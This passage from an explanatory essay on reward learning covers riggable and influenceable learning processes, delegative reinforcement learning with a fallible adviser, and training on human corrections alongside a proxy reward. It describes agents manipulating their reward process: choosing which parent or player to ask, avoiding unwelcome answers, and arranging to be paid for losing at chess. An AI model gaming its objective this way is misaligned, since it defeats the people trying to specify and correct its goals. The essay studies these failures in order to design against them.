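- It is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal them.
- It can also be unriggable but influenceable. In this case, the agent can't change the expected result, but its actions still affect what it learns in particular cases.

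The same question to a parent can be any of these, depending on what the parents would say.

| Parents' answers | Type of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is always 50%, but the choice decides the career if they disagree |
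| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career |

Being unriggable is not enough to prevent manipulation. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Its chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, but it now has to lose its own game, which is much easier than winning.

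The career example was tested on a small grid, with money one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The test treated the mother's answer as correct and compared two agents. The standard agent considered both careers equally likely until it asked a parent, then adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first. The *counterfactual* agent pursued the reward it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it actually went.

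| Parents' answers | What the standard agent did | Reward it expected | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

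In the first case, the standard agent already knew what the mother would say, but it had to hear her say it for the answer to count. In the second, it knew that either parent would say "doctor" and avoided asking.

An agent that can choose which NetHack players to consult is in a position similar to the child's. Suppose one player is satisfied with a healthy hero on the first level and another insists on winning. An agent that adopts their answers as its objective does better by asking the first. The designers can't rely on the agent's own estimates to reveal the problem, since the agent that asked nobody expected to earn 4.9 and actually earned −0.1. Counting wins would be an outside check, but if wins are sparse, the difference would take a long time to show.

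In a standard assistance game, the person's objective is fixed before play, so the agent can discover it but not change it. This protection depends on people having a fixed objective and on their answers being evidence of it. The counterfactual method requires designers to specify in advance whose answer counts, and it requires the agent to know or find out what that answer would have been. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can change it while the agent is running. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's plan to keep adjusting an agent's reward based on what its user says.

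### Asking an adviser about traps

An agent can't learn by trial and error when some mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two actions earns a reward of 1 every time, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state that earns nothing and that the agent can never leave. An agent that doesn't know which is which has no safe way to find out alone. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, it can hand a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does.

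The adviser doesn't have to be very good. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), the adviser must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every situation must have at least a small probability of taking a nearly optimal action. Otherwise, the adviser can act at random. In an earlier version, where only the adviser saw the rewards, the best action had to be the adviser's most likely choice.

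Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the procedure in detail. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane adviser takes only safe actions.
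3. If the action fails this check, the agent delegates the decision.
4. It updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

For example, suppose the agent knows that one of two doors is deadly and that the adviser always takes the safe one. Neither door passes the check, so the agent delegates to the adviser. When the adviser goes right, the agent learns that the right door is safe and can use it without help from then on.

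Kosoy proves a limit on the agent's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best policy for the true environment. The limit depends on the horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the limit on average regret per step falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the typical number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

The theorem is much less useful for an open-ended environment because the limit grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the horizon would have to exceed 10³⁶ steps before the theorem guaranteed anything, assuming the unspecified constant in the formula is about 1. The theorem also requires the true environment to be one of the hypotheses.

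The result allows environments with traps, as Kosoy's 2019 paper states explicitly. In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen objected that the result seems to apply only to *ergodic* environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other. Such environments have no traps, so this restriction would defeat the purpose of the method. Cohen cited a line in a proof that assumes the agent can reach every state from the starting state. That assumption doesn't exclude traps, because the agent may be unable to leave a state it can reach.

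A more serious problem is how much the method requires of the adviser. In the 2017 post, Kosoy admits that the requirements are unrealistic for people, and that the method can't model using AI to prevent catastrophes if the adviser must already be able to avoid them all. The post allows for "corrupt" states in which the adviser and the reward become unreliable, but the adviser has to know how to stay out of them.

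The agent can't safely test whether its adviser is sane. It would learn too late that the adviser walks into traps, and if the adviser never takes the best action, the agent may never try it either. Suppose the agent is advised by the NetHack player who never wears armour. If all its remaining hypotheses implied that armour was dangerous, the agent would never wear any itself. A sparse reward would not reveal the error, since the agent would have no games with armour to compare.

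The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward function. Delegation deals with uncertainty about what is dangerous, so it would have to be combined with another method to deal with uncertainty about what people want.

### Combining corrections with a proxy reward

A more practical approach is to train the agent on two imperfect signals at once, in the hope that each will compensate for the other's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ICoPro. After the agent plays, a person watches short segments of its play and can suggest a better action for a state in them. This is easier than demonstrating a whole task, and the person can leave segments that look fine uncorrected.

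The software then adjusts the agent's action values to raise the corrected action above the others by a set margin. Suppose the agent values left at 5 and right at 4, the person recommends right, and the margin is 0.5. The error is 5 + 0.5 − 4 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when the agent values right at least 0.5 higher than left. This stage ends once the agent's highest-valued action matches the person's corrections often enough, even if some corrected actions are not yet ahead by the full margin. The agent then trains on both the proxy reward and the corrections. In states without corrections, the software also trains the agent to stay close to its own earlier choices, which reduces the number of corrections it needs.

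Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with simulated and real people. They report that it matched people's preferences better than the methods they compared it with, and that the proxy reward helped it overcome poor corrections. These results are encouraging, but ICoPro doesn't explicitly estimate how likely each signal is to be wrong. It also puts advice directly into the agent's action values, as the ladder rule did in *Kangaroo*, so a bad correction could also affect the values of other states.

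The method relies on the proxy and the person being wrong in different states. Suppose the proxy is misleading in 20% of states and the person in 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of states. If the same expert designed the proxy and made the corrections, both could be wrong in as many as 10%. The agent would have no sign of a problem in those states because the signals would agree.

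A sparse proxy reward is less likely to share the expert's mistakes because it rewards very little, but it also does less to counteract a wrong correction. Jiang and colleagues expect the proxy to weaken the effect of bad corrections, but if the only reward is for winning NetHack, the agent has to win sometimes before this can happen. Until then, it learns almost entirely from the corrections. Researchers could test the method under sparse rewards by keeping the same faulty corrections, making the proxy reward gradually rarer, and measuring how long the agent keeps following the bad advice.
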